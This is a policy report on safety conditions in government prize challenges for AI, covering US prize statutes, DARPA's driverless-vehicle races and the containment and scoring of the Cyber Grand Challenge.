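# Safety conditions on government prize challenges that advance AI

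## What a government prize challenge is and what safety conditions it can carry

A government prize challenge is a contest in which a public body, called the sponsor, announces a goal, sets the rules, and pays whoever shows that they have reached it. The teams that compete are called entrants. Governments have run such contests for centuries. Napoleon's government offered 12,000 francs for a better way to preserve food, and in 1809 it paid Nicolas Appert, whose sealed jars led to modern canning. Since 2004, sponsors have also offered prizes for work on artificial intelligence, including self-driving vehicles, programs that find and repair software flaws, and systems that command groups of drones.

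Some of the AI capabilities that prize challenges advance can hurt people. The sponsor writes the rules of the challenge and can include safety conditions, which are rules meant to reduce that harm. How much these conditions can achieve depends first on how prizes work, because a sponsor controls less under a prize than under a grant.

### How a prize differs from a grant or a contract

Prize challenges are inducement prizes, which the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Prize Competitions* (2020) distinguishes from recognition prizes such as the Nobel. An inducement prize rewards people for reaching a goal that nobody has yet reached.

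Under a grant or contract, an agency picks an organization to do specific work and pays as the work goes on. A prize pays only the winners, for work they have already done. *Prize competitions*, a guide from the General Services Administration (GSA), which supports contests across the federal government, draws this contrast. The sponsor has to define success in advance but does not have to guess who will succeed or by what method. GSA's *Prize and challenge toolkit* (2026) calls this a major advantage because agencies judging proposals for future work tend to favor applicants with a track record over ones with a strange new idea. Zients (2010) gave much the same reasons in *Guidance on the Use of Challenges and Prizes to Promote Open Government*, the White House memo that urged agencies to run more contests.

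A prize challenge also shifts the risk of failure to the entrants. If none of them reaches the goal, the sponsor keeps the prize money, and the entrants must cover their own hardware, computing and salary costs. Some larger contests reduce this risk by paying winners at the end of each phase.

An agency gives up some control when it uses a prize instead of a grant or contract. Grants and contracts come with standard documentation, reporting and audit requirements, as Zients reminded agencies, and the government keeps a royalty-free license to inventions made with the money. A prize doesn't automatically include any of these terms. A sponsor may know little about what entrants are building until they submit it. Losers usually far outnumber winners, and they keep whatever they built and are owed no payment that the sponsor could withhold.

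The published rules of a prize challenge are binding. In 2012 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, offered $50,000 for a way to block automated phone calls. David Frankel, who sent in one of the roughly 800 submissions, lost and sued over the judging. The appeals court held that Frankel had entered into a contract with the agency by taking part, but not a procurement contract, as Posses (2016) reported in *FTC Contest Didn't Create Procurement Contract*. So he could not use the procedure by which losing bidders challenge government purchases. GAO, the congressional audit office that also hears such challenges, dismissed a protest by Frankel on similar grounds. A safety condition in a contest's rules should therefore carry at least the force of a contract term, and an entrant whom the judges disqualify under it probably has fewer ways to dispute the decision than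 a losing bidder would.

### How many there are

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University counted 607 federal prize competitions from 2020 to 2025 on the government's official contest website. Of these, 178 concerned health, life science or biomedical research.

Other counts are higher. GSA's toolkit puts the number at nearly 1,300 since 2010, and the Federation of American Scientists puts it at more than 2,000 by the end of fiscal year 2022. Crawford and Wulkan (2021), who made an earlier count for CSET in *Federal Prize Competitions*, warned that agencies do not post every contest on the website, so 607 is best treated as a minimum. The prize totals are small by government standards. Crawford and Wulkan found 814 contests between 2010 and 2020 with about $243 million in prizes, or 0.02 percent of federal research and development spending over the same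 years. That total excludes what agencies spent on running the contests.

AI contests seem to make up a growing share of the total. In a separate tally, CSET counted 27 federal contests on AI or cybersecurity in 2024, worth over $36 million, up from 17 worth $5.8 million in 2020. Some of the growth may come from a change in what the analysts counted, because the 2020 figures match those Crawford and Wulkan gave for AI contests alone. Of the 27 contests in 2024, the Department of Defense ran 19 and put up about nine-tenths of the money. There may be more AI contests if Congress takes up proposals like the AI Grand Challenges Act of 2024.

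### The main US prize law

Most of the general rules for prize challenges are in 15 U.S.C. 3719, the *Prize competitions* section of the U.S. Code. President Obama signed it in January 2011 as part of the America COMPETES Reauthorization Act, and Congress amended it in 2017. The section lets the head of any federal agency run a contest on any subject that could advance the agency's mission. The agency must consult widely on the topic and announce in advance who may enter, how much it will pay and how it will choose the winner.

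To win money, an individual must be a US citizen or permanent resident, and a company must be incorporated and have its primary place of business in the United States. Federal bodies and federal employees acting in their jobs cannot win money. These limits apply to the cash purse, so nothing in this part of the statute keeps a foreign team from entering for the experience or reading what the winners publish. *Prize Authority in the America COMPETES Reauthorization Act*, the White House guidance on the statute by Bershteyn and VanRoekel, notes that foreigners may win cash in contests under other prize laws.

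Every entrant must accept the risks of taking part and waive claims against the government for injury, death or lost property. The waiver holds even if a federal employee was negligent, but not in a case of willful misconduct. Entrants must also carry insurance, or show that they can pay, for claims by third parties for death, injury or property damage and claims by the government for damage to its own property. The agency sets the amount and may drop the insurance requirement. Bershteyn and VanRoekel advised agencies to fit the amount to the danger, and contrasted a contest to launch a rocket into space with one for students building software applications. The contrast is sensible for student projects, but an agency that assumed all software is low-risk would misjudge a contest in which the entries break into computers.

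The government may not acquire an interest in an entrant's intellectual property without written consent, though it may negotiate a license. An agency can write the license into the rules and require every entrant to accept them. According to the summary of the Federal Circuit's *Frankel v. United States* (2016), the rules of the FTC's phone-call contest required contestants to grant the agency a worldwide, royalty-free license that they could not withdraw, though they could still license the same work to others. If the rules don't address licensing, nothing in this law stops entrants from selling their work, publishing it or keeping it secret.

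The head of the agency, or a delegate, must approve any contest that may award more than $1 million. To offer a prize above $50 million, the agency must first notify two congressional committees in writing and wait 30 days, though the committees cannot veto the prize.

Several of these provisions are safety rules in a loose sense, but they protect different people. The insurance requirement protects bystanders most, because it makes them more likely to be compensated and because insurers have their own reasons to ask about a vehicle's brakes. The waiver of claims protects the Treasury but leaves an injured entrant worse off. The limits on intellectual property protect entrants from the sponsor. The citizenship rule keeps prize money in the country, but it is not a security check, because the law does not require anyone to vet the winners. The thresholds are based on cost, so they would cover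 an expensive contest for better batteries but miss a cheap one for malicious software.

The U.S. Code section has no clause on misuse of what entrants build or on the danger of speeding up a capability's development. The closest passage covers export controls and nonproliferation laws. In it, Congress provided that offering a prize does not make the government responsible for whether entrants comply with those laws, though entrants must still comply.

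The Pentagon, which dominates AI contests, can also use its own statute, 10 U.S.C. 4025 (*Prizes for Advanced Technology Achievements*). This statute has no clauses on liability, insurance or intellectual property, and it allows procurement contracts as prizes. An under secretary must approve cash prizes above $2 million and any prize worth more than $20 million. Congress doubled both thresholds in December 2025. The Pentagon must notify Congress within 15 days after awarding a prize contract worth more than $20 million, whereas the general law requires notice before the prize is offered.

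### Four kinds of safety condition

Neither statute stops an agency from adding its own safety conditions. The possible conditions fall into four kinds, each shown here with an invented example.

- A *containment condition* limits where and how systems may run. Example: every entry runs on computers with no link to the internet, and a referee can cut the power.
- A *scoring condition* builds safety into the score. Example: a delivery robot that touches a pedestrian dummy gets zero for that run.
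- A *release term* settles what entrants must publish, may publish or must withhold, and when. Example: teams report each software flaw privately to the software's maintainers and wait 90 days before they publish it.
- A *use condition* limits what a system may be for, during the contest or afterwards. Example: a team that accepts the prize may not sell its drone software for attacks on people.

One rule can belong to two kinds, and sponsors have reasons besides safety for many rules. Appert had to publish his canning method to receive the reward, a release term meant to benefit everyone who wanted to preserve food. An isolated network keeps hostile code away from the public and also stops entrants from cheating. A rule written for fairness can still count as a safety condition if it lowers a risk, because the effect matters more than the motive.

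### Three risks

Accidents during the event are the most familiar risk. A driverless vehicle could leave the course and hit a spectator, or a program that attacks software could escape its test network and reach a working hospital system. Containment conditions, such as a fence around the test course, address this risk directly, and sponsors can check them on the day. But they apply only during the event, so they don't protect anyone from the same vehicle on a public road a year later.

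Misuse occurs after the challenge ends, when someone uses an entrant's system, or the published method behind it, to do harm. The risk is greatest for dual-use systems, which serve both protection and attack, or both civilian and military ends. A program that finds software flaws, for example, helps both maintainers who want to repair them and thieves who want to break in. Release terms and use conditions both affect this risk, but each has a weakness. Requiring entrants to withhold a tool keeps it from maintainers as well as thieves, and a sponsor that requires publication cannot take the tool back. A use condition allows the tool to circulate among permitted users, but someone has to notice violations and act on them long after the sponsor has paid the prize and lost most of its influence over the teams.

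Scoring conditions address both of these risks because they shape the system itself. If judges penalize a robot for every near miss, teams have a reason to make it more cautious, and that caution may last after the contest. But it extends only to what the judges measured, so a robot built to avoid pedestrian dummies may not avoid children.

The last risk is that the capability arrives earlier than it otherwise would. Unlike misuse, this does not require anyone to get hold of an entrant's system. Even if the sponsor keeps the winning program locked away, the contest will have shown rivals that the goal is within reach, trained a few hundred people and drawn investors to the field. Sponsors want these effects. Zients's list of the benefits of prizes includes private investment worth many times the purse, better skills among participants and a change in what the public thinks possible. Earlier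 arrival is good for a vaccine or a tool that only repairs software, but if a capability helps attackers more than defenders, it leaves less time to prepare.

None of the four kinds of condition does much to keep a capability from arriving early. Strict release terms can slow diffusion, the spread of a capability beyond those who first built it. The sponsor makes the bigger choice before drafting any rules, when it decides what to reward and whether to hold the contest.

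### The comparison with a world without the prize

A contest brings a capability forward if the capability would have arrived later without it. The imagined case without the contest is called the counterfactual. Suppose a team wins a prize in 2030 with the first robot that can do some task. The contest brought the robot forward by three years if a company would otherwise have built one in 2033, but not at all if a company would have built one in 2030 anyway. The win looks the same to observers in both cases, so it does not show whether the contest made a difference.

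The effect of a contest is the harm that follows when it is held, minus the harm that would have followed without it. The effect of a safety condition is the harm that follows from the contest with the condition, minus the harm from the same contest without it. These two effects can have opposite signs. For example, an isolated network might prevent a serious accident in a contest that still leaves the world worse off on balance because it speeds up attackers. A sponsor can also take credit for a condition that entrants would have met anyway.

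Simple before-and-after comparisons can predictably misjudge a prize's effect. They can overstate it because sponsors tend to pick goals that look nearly reachable, and teams that are already close have the most reason to enter, so some of the progress after the announcement may have happened anyway. They can also understate it, since a contest that nobody wins may train people who succeed five years later at a company, which the final scores won't show.

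Federal reporting does not show how much difference a prize made. The White House science office must explain to Congress why a prize was a better method than a grant or a contract for every contest under the general law. That explanation compares ways of paying for a goal and assumes that reaching the goal sooner is good. Experts have systematically evaluated only a small number of prizes, according to the Congressional Research Service. CSET's analysts nonetheless call prizes a proven incentive and describe failure as rare, partly because they count a contest without a winner as a useful benchmark for later efforts. Hardly any contest could fail by that standard, and it does not measure how much a prize changed.

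Better evidence has to come from outside the contest. It includes what the entrants were working on before the announcement and who was funding that work, how fast work on similar problems without a prize progressed over the same years, and whether and when teams that never entered reached the same result.

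## DARPA's driverless vehicle races, 2004 to 2007

Between 2004 and 2007 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the Pentagon, held three races for self-driving vehicles to advance the technology for military use. Congress had set a goal that a third of the armed forces' ground combat vehicles would be unmanned by 2015, and most experts thought that existing research programs could not deliver the technology, according to Urmson, Anhalt and colleagues (2008), in *Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments*. The vehicles were clearly a danger to people at the races, since DARPA accepted ones weighing up to 20 tons in 2005.

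### The three races

For the first race, DARPA offered $1 million to the team with the fastest vehicle to finish a 142-mile course through the Mojave Desert within ten hours. More than 100 teams applied. DARPA cut them to 25 finalists, according to the journal article *DARPA Grand Challenge*, and 15 vehicles started on March 13, 2004. None covered a tenth of the course. One crashed into a fence, and another went into reverse when it reached some sagebrush. The vehicle that went farthest, from Carnegie Mellon University, took a hairpin turn too fast after about 7.5 miles (DARPA, 2014).

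DARPA announced a second race the next day and later doubled the prize. On October 8, 2005, 23 vehicles set out from Primm, Nevada, on a 132-mile desert course. Five finished, four of them within ten hours. Stanford University's car, Stanley, won in 6 hours 53 minutes, about 11 minutes ahead of the next vehicle. The fifth finisher, a huge truck called TerraMax, idled in the desert overnight and completed the course the next day. DARPA (2006) reported to Congress that all but one of the 23 vehicles went farther than any had in 2004.

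The main advance between the two races was in software. DARPA judged that every vehicle in the 2005 race was mechanically able to finish. Stanford's team started with an ordinary Volkswagen Touareg and added five laser range finders, a camera, radar and six computers. Its software combined the sensor readings into a map of drivable ground and used it to choose a direction and speed. During the drive, the software also used patches of ground just ahead that the lasers had measured as flat to learn what drivable ground looked like in the camera images. The camera had a longer range than the lasers, so the car could go faster and still detect the road far enough ahead. The team had a rough version of the whole system running by December 2004, ten months before the race, and a separate group did all the testing.

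The increase in the longest distance driven, from 7.5 miles in 2004 to 132 in 2005, probably overstates the technical progress made in those 19 months. In 2005 DARPA used a different course, had more applicants, and tested them harder before letting them start.

The third race, the Urban Challenge, took place on November 3, 2007, on the streets of a closed air force base in Victorville, California. Eleven entries shared the roads with one another and with 30 cars driven by professionals, according to DARPA's account of the day. Six finished the course of about 53 miles, three of them without human help. Carnegie Mellon's Boss won in 4 hours 10 minutes, roughly 19 minutes faster than Stanford's Junior, and Virginia Tech came third. *Scientists work at creating a 'robocar'* (2007) lists the prizes as $2 million, $1 million and $500,000.

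| | 2004 | 2005 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | Desert, 142 miles | Desert, 132 miles | Streets with traffic, about 53 miles |
| Applications | 106 | 195 | 89 |
| Vehicles in the final | 15 | 23 | 11 |
| Finishers | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| First prize | $1 million, unclaimed | $2 million | $2 million |

The 2007 race was only partly a prize challenge in the strict sense, because DARPA also paid for development. Carnegie Mellon's team worked under a DARPA contract and had money from General Motors, Caterpillar and Continental. Other teams entered through a second track, which offered $50,000 for reaching the qualifying event and $100,000 for qualifying for the final (DARPA, 2006). So not all of the race's results can be attributed to the prize.

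### The stop switch and the other safety rules

The April 2003 version of DARPA's *Grand Challenge Rules* for the first race made a remote emergency stop the main protection for people near the course. After feedback from potential entrants, DARPA decided to supply and operate this system so that teams would not have to develop their own. It also took over providing safety vehicles and set no specific requirement for liability insurance.

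The stop system had two modes. In normal mode, the vehicle's software brought it to a halt but kept everything running so that it could continue once the danger had passed. Disable mode cut the engine and as many other systems as necessary, and was for vehicles that DARPA had disqualified or that had failed to stop in normal mode. Each vehicle also needed an external button that a person could safely reach and press while the vehicle moved at walking pace.

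Teams had to design their vehicles so that cutting the power would make them safe. Team Caltech's *Technical Paper* (2003) describes a gas spring fitted beside the motor that worked the brake pedal. If the motor lost power during an emergency stop, the spring pressed the brake. Without such a device, a switch that cut power to the computers could have left a heavy vehicle rolling.

Vehicles also had to sound a loud intermittent warning and flash amber lights for at least five seconds before moving. DARPA would stop and disqualify any vehicle that crossed the edge of the marked corridor, and could disqualify one for speeding. It banned vehicles designed to crush obstacles or push them aside. These rules were scoring conditions, but they also protected the desert and anyone in it. DARPA admitted that it could not guarantee a course free of people.

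Each vehicle had to pass an inspection and a short driving test before the race. DARPA said that passing did not mean it vouched for the vehicle's safety.

The checks were much more extensive in 2005. DARPA staff reviewed 136 videos and visited 118 teams, where each vehicle made three runs on a course of about 200 meters with turns and obstacles. The agency then brought 43 teams to a racetrack for eight days. Vehicles had to pass a safety check and a test of the stop system before anyone assessed their driving. The team visits could also improve a vehicle. Princeton University's entry failed to avoid several trash cans in May 2005, according to PAVE's *2005 Grand Challenge*, a page by the university's vehicle engineering group, but it passed when DARPA visited again in August. It later drove 10 miles in the final.

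On race day in 2005, DARPA staff followed each vehicle in a pickup truck with a stop control. The vehicles started five minutes apart, whereas under the 2003 rules they would all have started at once. A permit from the Bureau of Land Management, the federal agency that managed the land, also helped limit the field to 25 vehicles.

This supervision took a lot of people and money. DARPA spent about $7.8 million running the 2005 event, almost four times the prize, and used more than 200 staff in the final two weeks. Much of the money paid for ordinary organization, but it also covered the 30 trucks, the stop equipment and a tracking network that needed four hilltop towers. A sponsor that budgets only for the prize could not afford this kind of containment.

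For the Urban Challenge, DARPA again used chase vehicles, stop controls and a command center from which staff could halt every entry at once. It also put up more than four miles of concrete barriers for the qualifying courses. The traffic cars had safety cages and fire systems to protect their drivers.

The largest change was that DARPA judged the entries on California's driving rules. The criteria included staying in lane, stopping at stop lines, keeping a minimum distance from the car ahead and taking turns correctly at intersections, according to Nuit Blanche's blog post *Small summary of what DARPA's Urban Challenge entails* (2007). Judges penalized wrong or dangerous driving with extra time. Austin Robot Technology's *DARPA Urban Challenge Technical Report* (2007) gives meeting all the criteria safely and robustly as the team's main goal.

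It is harder to tell whether the penalties changed who won. The top three teams placed in the order of their published times, so the scoring may have affected how teams built their cars more than it affected the result.

### What happened on the course in 2007

The stop switch prevented at least one serious crash. TerraMax, a returning entrant, went off course in a parking lot, and DARPA halted it moments before it would have driven into a building. By DARPA's count, only one robot struck a human-driven traffic car during eight days of qualifying runs. Officials removed other entries for driving too cautiously. Defense Industry Daily's *DARPA Urban Challenge 2007* (2007) reported that two of them went so slowly that they blocked traffic.

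The best-documented failure is a collision between the entries from MIT and Cornell University, which engineers from both teams reconstructed from the cars' logs in *The MIT–Cornell Collision and Why It Happened* (Fletcher, Teller and colleagues, 2008). Cornell's car, Skynet, reached an intersection first. Its software wrongly detected an obstacle, so the car stopped, backed up and tried the turn again. MIT's car, Talos, came up behind. A bug had made the lane appear about three meters wider than it was, and Talos drove around Skynet's chase vehicle when it should have waited in line.

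Talos's software recognized an object as moving only if it went faster than 3 meters per second. Skynet was moving forward at about half that speed, so Talos treated it as a fixed obstacle, passed it on the left and then turned right into its path.

DARPA's pause command took effect 0.4 seconds before the impact, too late to prevent it. Talos was still moving at about 3 miles per hour when the cars touched. Both cars had minor scrapes and finished the race. The low speed protected them at least as much as the pause command did. Boss could drive at 30 miles per hour, and at that speed a car travels more than 17 feet in 0.4 seconds.

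Some of the safety measures contributed to the crash. Concrete barriers beside a spectator area left so little room at the turn that Skynet's software repeatedly failed to find a way through. Both teams had also tuned their cars to get into the correct lane quickly, because one qualifying test required them to merge while avoiding heavy oncoming traffic. The road they were entering this time was one-way, so the tuning served no purpose, and it steered the two cars toward the same space. The barriers were still worth having, because keeping vehicles away from a crowd matters more than avoiding a scraped car. The tuning is more worrying, because it shows how a test meant to reward safe driving can lead to unsafe driving in a situation it doesn't cover.

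Remote stops could also create danger. In a near miss earlier that day, DARPA paused one car just after it changed lanes, expecting the car behind to pass on the left. But the car behind had already begun moving into the same lane, and DARPA had to pause it as well to prevent a crash. In another incident, DARPA ordered the whole field to stop while Boss was swerving, which left Boss too close to a wall to continue for about a minute.

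DARPA called the MIT–Cornell contact the first true accident of the day, and Urmson and colleagues counted only one collision between vehicles in the final. But Fletcher and colleagues list another, about an hour and a half earlier, in which Talos and a car named Caroline touched in an open area of the course. DARPA's summary therefore omits one of the two known collisions between robots in the final. The joint study is a better model for learning from accidents, and the MIT team published its race logs with it.

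The cars could handle a limited kind of city. Urmson and colleagues pointed out that the course had no pedestrians, traffic lights or varied weather. They had tested Boss on more than 250 driving situations, but they warned that it was too easy to "teach to the test" and said that proving such a car safe was an unsolved problem.

### From the races to robotaxis

The races spread the technology mainly through the engineers who competed in them. Google started its self-driving car project in 2009 under Sebastian Thrun, who had led Stanford's team, and soon hired Chris Urmson, the technical director of Carnegie Mellon's 2007 team. Urmson later founded the self-driving company Aurora with Sterling Anderson and Drew Bagnell, who had also been on the Carnegie Mellon team. Two other members of that team, Bryan Salesky and Dave Ferguson, co-founded Argo AI and Nuro, respectively.

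Hardware also spread, even from entrants that lost. Team DAD, a small California entrant, went only 26 miles in 2005, but its vehicle carried a rotating unit of 64 lasers that could scan in every direction. The brothers behind the team owned Velodyne, then an audio equipment company, which turned the device into a product. In 2007, both Boss and Talos carried Velodyne's 64-laser sensor.

DARPA's release terms made this kind of spread easier. DARPA kept each team's technical paper confidential until the 2004 race ended, then published the papers without the attachments that teams had marked as proprietary. It claimed no rights to the entrants' inventions, so teams could still sell what they had built. In 2005 it again published the papers so that teams and other roboticists could learn from one another. Foreign researchers could read them too, although DARPA had allowed foreign entities into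 the first race only as members of teams led from the United States.

A paid driverless service took much longer. Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, began charging for rides around Phoenix in December 2018, at first with human safety drivers in the cars. It opened rides without a driver to the general public in October 2020, almost 13 years after the Urban Challenge. In spring 2025, Waymo reported more than 250,000 paid rides a week. Robotaxis are now a business in some American and Chinese cities, but they are still far from replacing human drivers. R&D World's retrospective on the races describes driverless vehicles in Austin, San Francisco and Shanghai, with companies such as Waymo and Tesla betting on large robotaxi networks.

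The military result was much weaker. The armed forces came nowhere near having a third of their ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015, even though Congress had asked for "unmanned remotely controlled technology," which would have included vehicles that soldiers steered from a distance. DARPA had reason for optimism in 2006, because Oshkosh, the company behind TerraMax, had just used technology from the race to demonstrate an unmanned Army truck for carrying ammunition and other supplies. But the desert course represented a resupply trip, and DARPA acknowledged that nobody had yet built a vehicle that could operate safely in all environments, including close to soldiers.

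### Whether the races started the industry

In DARPA's 2014 retrospective, agency officer Scott Wadle called the competitors' fresh thinking "the spark" for major advances in driverless ground vehicles. DARPA later held a computer security contest, hoping for a similar effect.

There is good evidence that the first race brought in new people. Of the 195 teams that applied in 2005, 160 were new, and Stanford's winning team formed only in July 2004. The 43 semifinalist teams together had more than 1,000 members. Carmakers also took part and looked for uses for the technology in ordinary cars. A team led by Ford engineers explored some of these uses in *A Perspective on Emerging Automotive Safety Applications* (McBride, Ivan and colleagues, 2008).

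Work on driverless cars began before the 2004 race. In 1995 a Carnegie Mellon vehicle steered itself for about 98 percent of a trip from Pittsburgh to San Diego, while people worked the pedals. The same year, Ernst Dickmanns's group in Germany sent a modified Mercedes from Munich to Denmark and back, mostly under computer control. Carnegie Mellon and Stanford both had strong robotics or AI laboratories before they entered the races. After the races ended, Google paid for years of work without a prize.

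The races therefore more likely sped up the industry's arrival than created it. They brought together the people whom Google and other companies would hire, and they made it much easier to believe that a car could drive itself. This may have saved several years, though cheaper sensors and computers might soon have drawn a large company into the field anyway.

### Road safety after the races

Once the cars left closed courses, road regulators imposed most of the public controls on them. California began issuing permits for tests on public roads in 2014. Companies had to show they could cover $5 million in damages and had to report collisions to the state. They needed further permits to remove the driver and to charge passengers.

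Investigations and recalls addressed dangers that companies had not found in their own tests. In 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that Uber had not designed its software to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. In October 2023 a car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, struck a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and the company recalled 950 cars to change their software. In 2025 Waymo recalled the software in more than 1,200 cars after minor crashes into gates, chains and similar barriers.

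Some road rules for driverless cars resemble DARPA's. Regulators expect the cars to obey traffic law, and California requires a communication link between a driverless test car and a remote operator. These similarities are weak evidence that regulators borrowed from the contest, because any state would apply its traffic law to a new kind of car, and emergency stops were common on industrial machines long before 2004. One difference is that DARPA's staff followed each vehicle and could stop it, while robotaxi companies monitor their own fleets.

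After the 2007 race, Urmson and colleagues suggested that a car in difficulty should ask a remote human for help. They estimated that help on three occasions would have saved Boss about 15 minutes. Robotaxi companies now use remote staff similarly, though DARPA's contest required the cars to work without them. The rules for DARPA's first race had no equivalent of two of the main protections on public roads: proof that a company can pay for damage, and mandatory collision reports.

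## The Cyber Grand Challenge, 2014 to 2016

DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge was a contest for machines that could find software flaws, prove they were real and repair them without human help. The agency announced it in October 2013, released the test platform in June 2014 and held the final in Las Vegas on August 4, 2016. Mike Walker, the DARPA manager who launched the contest, wanted it to do for computer security what the vehicle races had done for driverless cars. Human experts still did most of the work of defending software, and DARPA (2014) warned that they could take months to analyze an attack and write and distribute a repair.

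Each entry was a cyber reasoning system, a program that automatically finds software flaws and may also prove or patch them. The technology is dual-use because finding and triggering a flaw is much of an attacker's work. DARPA therefore had to keep live attack code inside the contest and decide what entrants could do with their systems afterwards.

### Entrants and prizes

More than 100 teams entered. Those on the open track paid their own costs. On the proposal track, DARPA gave contracts to the organizations with the most convincing plans and expected to pay each one $750,000 per phase for two yearlong phases. As with the 2007 vehicle race, not everything that entrants built can be attributed to the prize.

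DARPA ran the contest under the general prize law and applied the law's citizenship rule to all entrants, not only the winners. It also barred government bodies of any country, and any person or company on a US sanctions list. But team members could have any nationality, and DARPA confirmed that a foreign citizen could enter through a company set up in the United States.

In the qualifying event on June 3, 2015, machines built by 28 teams had 24 hours to work on the same 131 flawed programs. Together they found flaws in more than 99 of the programs, according to *What is Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016), a post by LegitBS, the group that ran the hacking contest at the DEF CON security conference. Seven teams advanced to the final. The security company Trail of Bits' entry found flaws in 65 programs and rewrote 94, but a serious mistake dropped it to ninth place, according to the company's *How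 We Fared in the Cyber Grand Challenge* (2015).

ForAllSecure, a Pittsburgh startup, won the $2 million first prize with its system Mayhem. The software company GrammaTech and the University of Virginia won $1 million with Xandra. Graduate students at the University of California, Santa Barbara, who compete as Shellphish, took third place and $750,000 with Mechanical Phish. The other finalists included a team from the defense contractor Raytheon and a pair of researchers from the University of Idaho, according to *DARPA*, a Department of Defense article on the final. DARPA also offered $750,000 to each open-track team that qualified. That brought the prize pool to as much as $6.75 million, according to Thompson and Vidas (2018), who worked on the contest's security.

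### How a round worked and what earned points

DARPA modeled the final on capture the flag, a type of hacking contest in which teams defend copies of the same flawed programs while trying to break into their rivals' copies. The programs were new to every team. The machines received only compiled code, which processors run, and not the more readable source code that programmers write.

*House Rules* (Price, Zhivich and colleagues, 2018), an account of the scoring by its designers, reports that the final had 96 rounds and 82 challenge sets, each made up of one or more flawed programs. At most 30 sets were in play at once. Rounds lasted at least four minutes, with breaks of at least 30 seconds between them. In any round, a machine could submit a repaired version of a program, rules for filtering the network traffic that reached it, or a proof of vulnerability, an input that shows a flaw is real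 by triggering it.

In the qualifying event, a proof of vulnerability only had to crash the program in a way that suggested a security flaw. The final required one of two stronger proofs. The first was to crash the program with two values inside the processor set to numbers fixed beforehand in an exchange between the machine and the referee software. This represented an attack that takes control of a computer. The second was to make the program reveal four bytes from a page of secret data, which represented theft.

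For each challenge set in each round, a machine's score was the product of three numbers:

score = availability × security × evaluation

Availability ran from 0 to 1 and fell if a repaired program failed tests of its normal functions, ran slowly or used too much memory. Security was 2 if no rival broke into the program in that round and 1 if any rival did. Evaluation started at 1 and rose by one-sixth for each rival whose copy the machine broke into, up to 2. A machine that kept a program working perfectly, blocked every attack and broke into three of its six rivals' copies scored 1 × 2 × 1.5 = 3.

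DARPA described the contest as one for defensive systems, but under this formula a successful attack could be worth as much as a successful defense. The qualifying event had favored defense more clearly. A machine could score on a program only if it submitted a version that blocked at least one attack written by the program's author, so a machine that only attacked scored zero. The organizers dropped these reference attacks from the final because they expected the attacks to fail once machines began altering the programs. As a result, in an example from Price and colleagues, a machine that only attacked an idle rival would score 4, the same as one that attacked and defended perfectly.

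Submitting a repair also lost a machine points, because the program went offline for a round and scored zero while DARPA inspected the new version and rivals studied it. Leaving aside points for its own attacks, a machine that repaired a program before anyone had broken into it lost 2 points, then gained 1 point for each later round in which the repair stopped a break-in. Since machines broke into only 20 of the 82 sets, repairing everything in advance was a losing strategy. Price and colleagues concluded that waiting for a successful attack would have scored more, and that reference attacks in the final might have given teams more reason to defend. Discouraging early repairs was a significant scoring mistake in a contest meant to produce automatic repair.

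### How DARPA contained the attacks

DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge Rules* (2014) placed the contest on a closed, monitored network. As further containment, the programs ran on DECREE (DARPA Experimental Cyber Research Evaluation Environment), an operating system that DARPA built on top of Linux and called "incompatible with any other software in the world."

Ordinary programs use system calls to ask the operating system for services such as opening a file or sending data. Modern operating systems have hundreds, but DECREE had seven, which let a program stop, send data, receive data, wait for data, claim memory, release memory and get random numbers. A contest program could not open a file or start a network connection, so an attacker who took it over would gain very little. DECREE programs also had their own file format, as LegitBS explained, so an attack on one was useless against a bank's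 web server.

DECREE had purposes besides safety. Because the software existed nowhere else, no team could study it in advance, and the machines had to determine on their own what each program did. The small number of system calls also made a program behave the same way every time it received the same input, so researchers could repeat the results.

The next layer was an air gap, a physical separation between the contest computers and all outside networks. DARPA put the machines on a raised stage so that no extra cables could reach them. A robot carried data out on optical discs and never brought discs back in. Staff could not take phones in or out, and once the final began, they could not restart or change anything. According to *Lights, Not Las Vegas Style, August 4th, noon PDT*, an account of the day, the organizers left the cabling visible to show the audience that the machines had no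 hidden inputs.

This layer protected the public only during the final. The qualifying event took place over the internet, and teams could run their machines wherever they liked. Before the final, one team wrote code that sent a text message to its members' phones whenever a practice match began, and asked whether DARPA minded. DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2016) said that it did not. Teams therefore had to provide any isolation themselves for most of the two years they spent building and testing their machines.

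Inside the air gap, the machines had no direct connection to one another. *CGC Monitor*, by Thompson and Vidas, describes the final as a brokered game, in which a central system carries out every move. To attack a rival, a machine sent its proof of vulnerability to DARPA's computers, and DARPA launched it at the chosen target from a dedicated machine. Each launch could run for at most 15 seconds and use at most 64 megabytes of memory. A team could make ten launches per round against each program on each rival's computer, so it could not win by flooding the others with traffic. DARPA also mixed the attacks with harmless requests and hid where each had come from, so a defender had to examine the contents of the traffic and could not just block its rivals.

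The last layer, the CGC Monitor, checked whether entrants were attacking the contest itself. Skilled hackers were competing for millions of dollars of public money, and breaking into the scoring computers might have been easier than winning honestly. Thompson and his colleagues built a simulated copy of the whole infrastructure and ran many instances of it on 32 servers during the final. In the simulation, they ran the entrants' attacks, filters and repaired programs, and watched the kernel, the most privileged part of the operating system. Signs of subversion included a program trying to raise its own privileges, changes to the tables that control memory, and code running when it should not have been. The monitoring software ran outside the simulated computers, where a hostile program could not easily switch it off.

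The monitor found no attempts to subvert the infrastructure. The checks may have deterred cheating, since a team could have lost its prize for it and DARPA refused to tell entrants how it checked for violations. It is also possible that nobody ever planned to cheat.

Some measures had nothing to do with safety. For example, DARPA generated the contest's random numbers from a starting value that combined a phrase from each of the seven teams with one of its own, so that nobody could predict or choose the numbers. None of the main measures served only safety, though DECREE came closest.

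| Measure | Contribution to safety | Contribution to fair play |
|---|---|---|
| DECREE | Attacks did not work on ordinary software | No team knew the software in advance |
| Air gap | Attack code could not reach the internet | Nobody outside could help a machine |
| Brokered attacks | Attacks went only to their assigned targets | All teams had the same limits |
| CGC Monitor | Staff could detect an attempt to break out of the game | Staff could detect an attempt to tamper with the scoring |
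| Shared random numbers | None | Neither DARPA nor any team could predict them |

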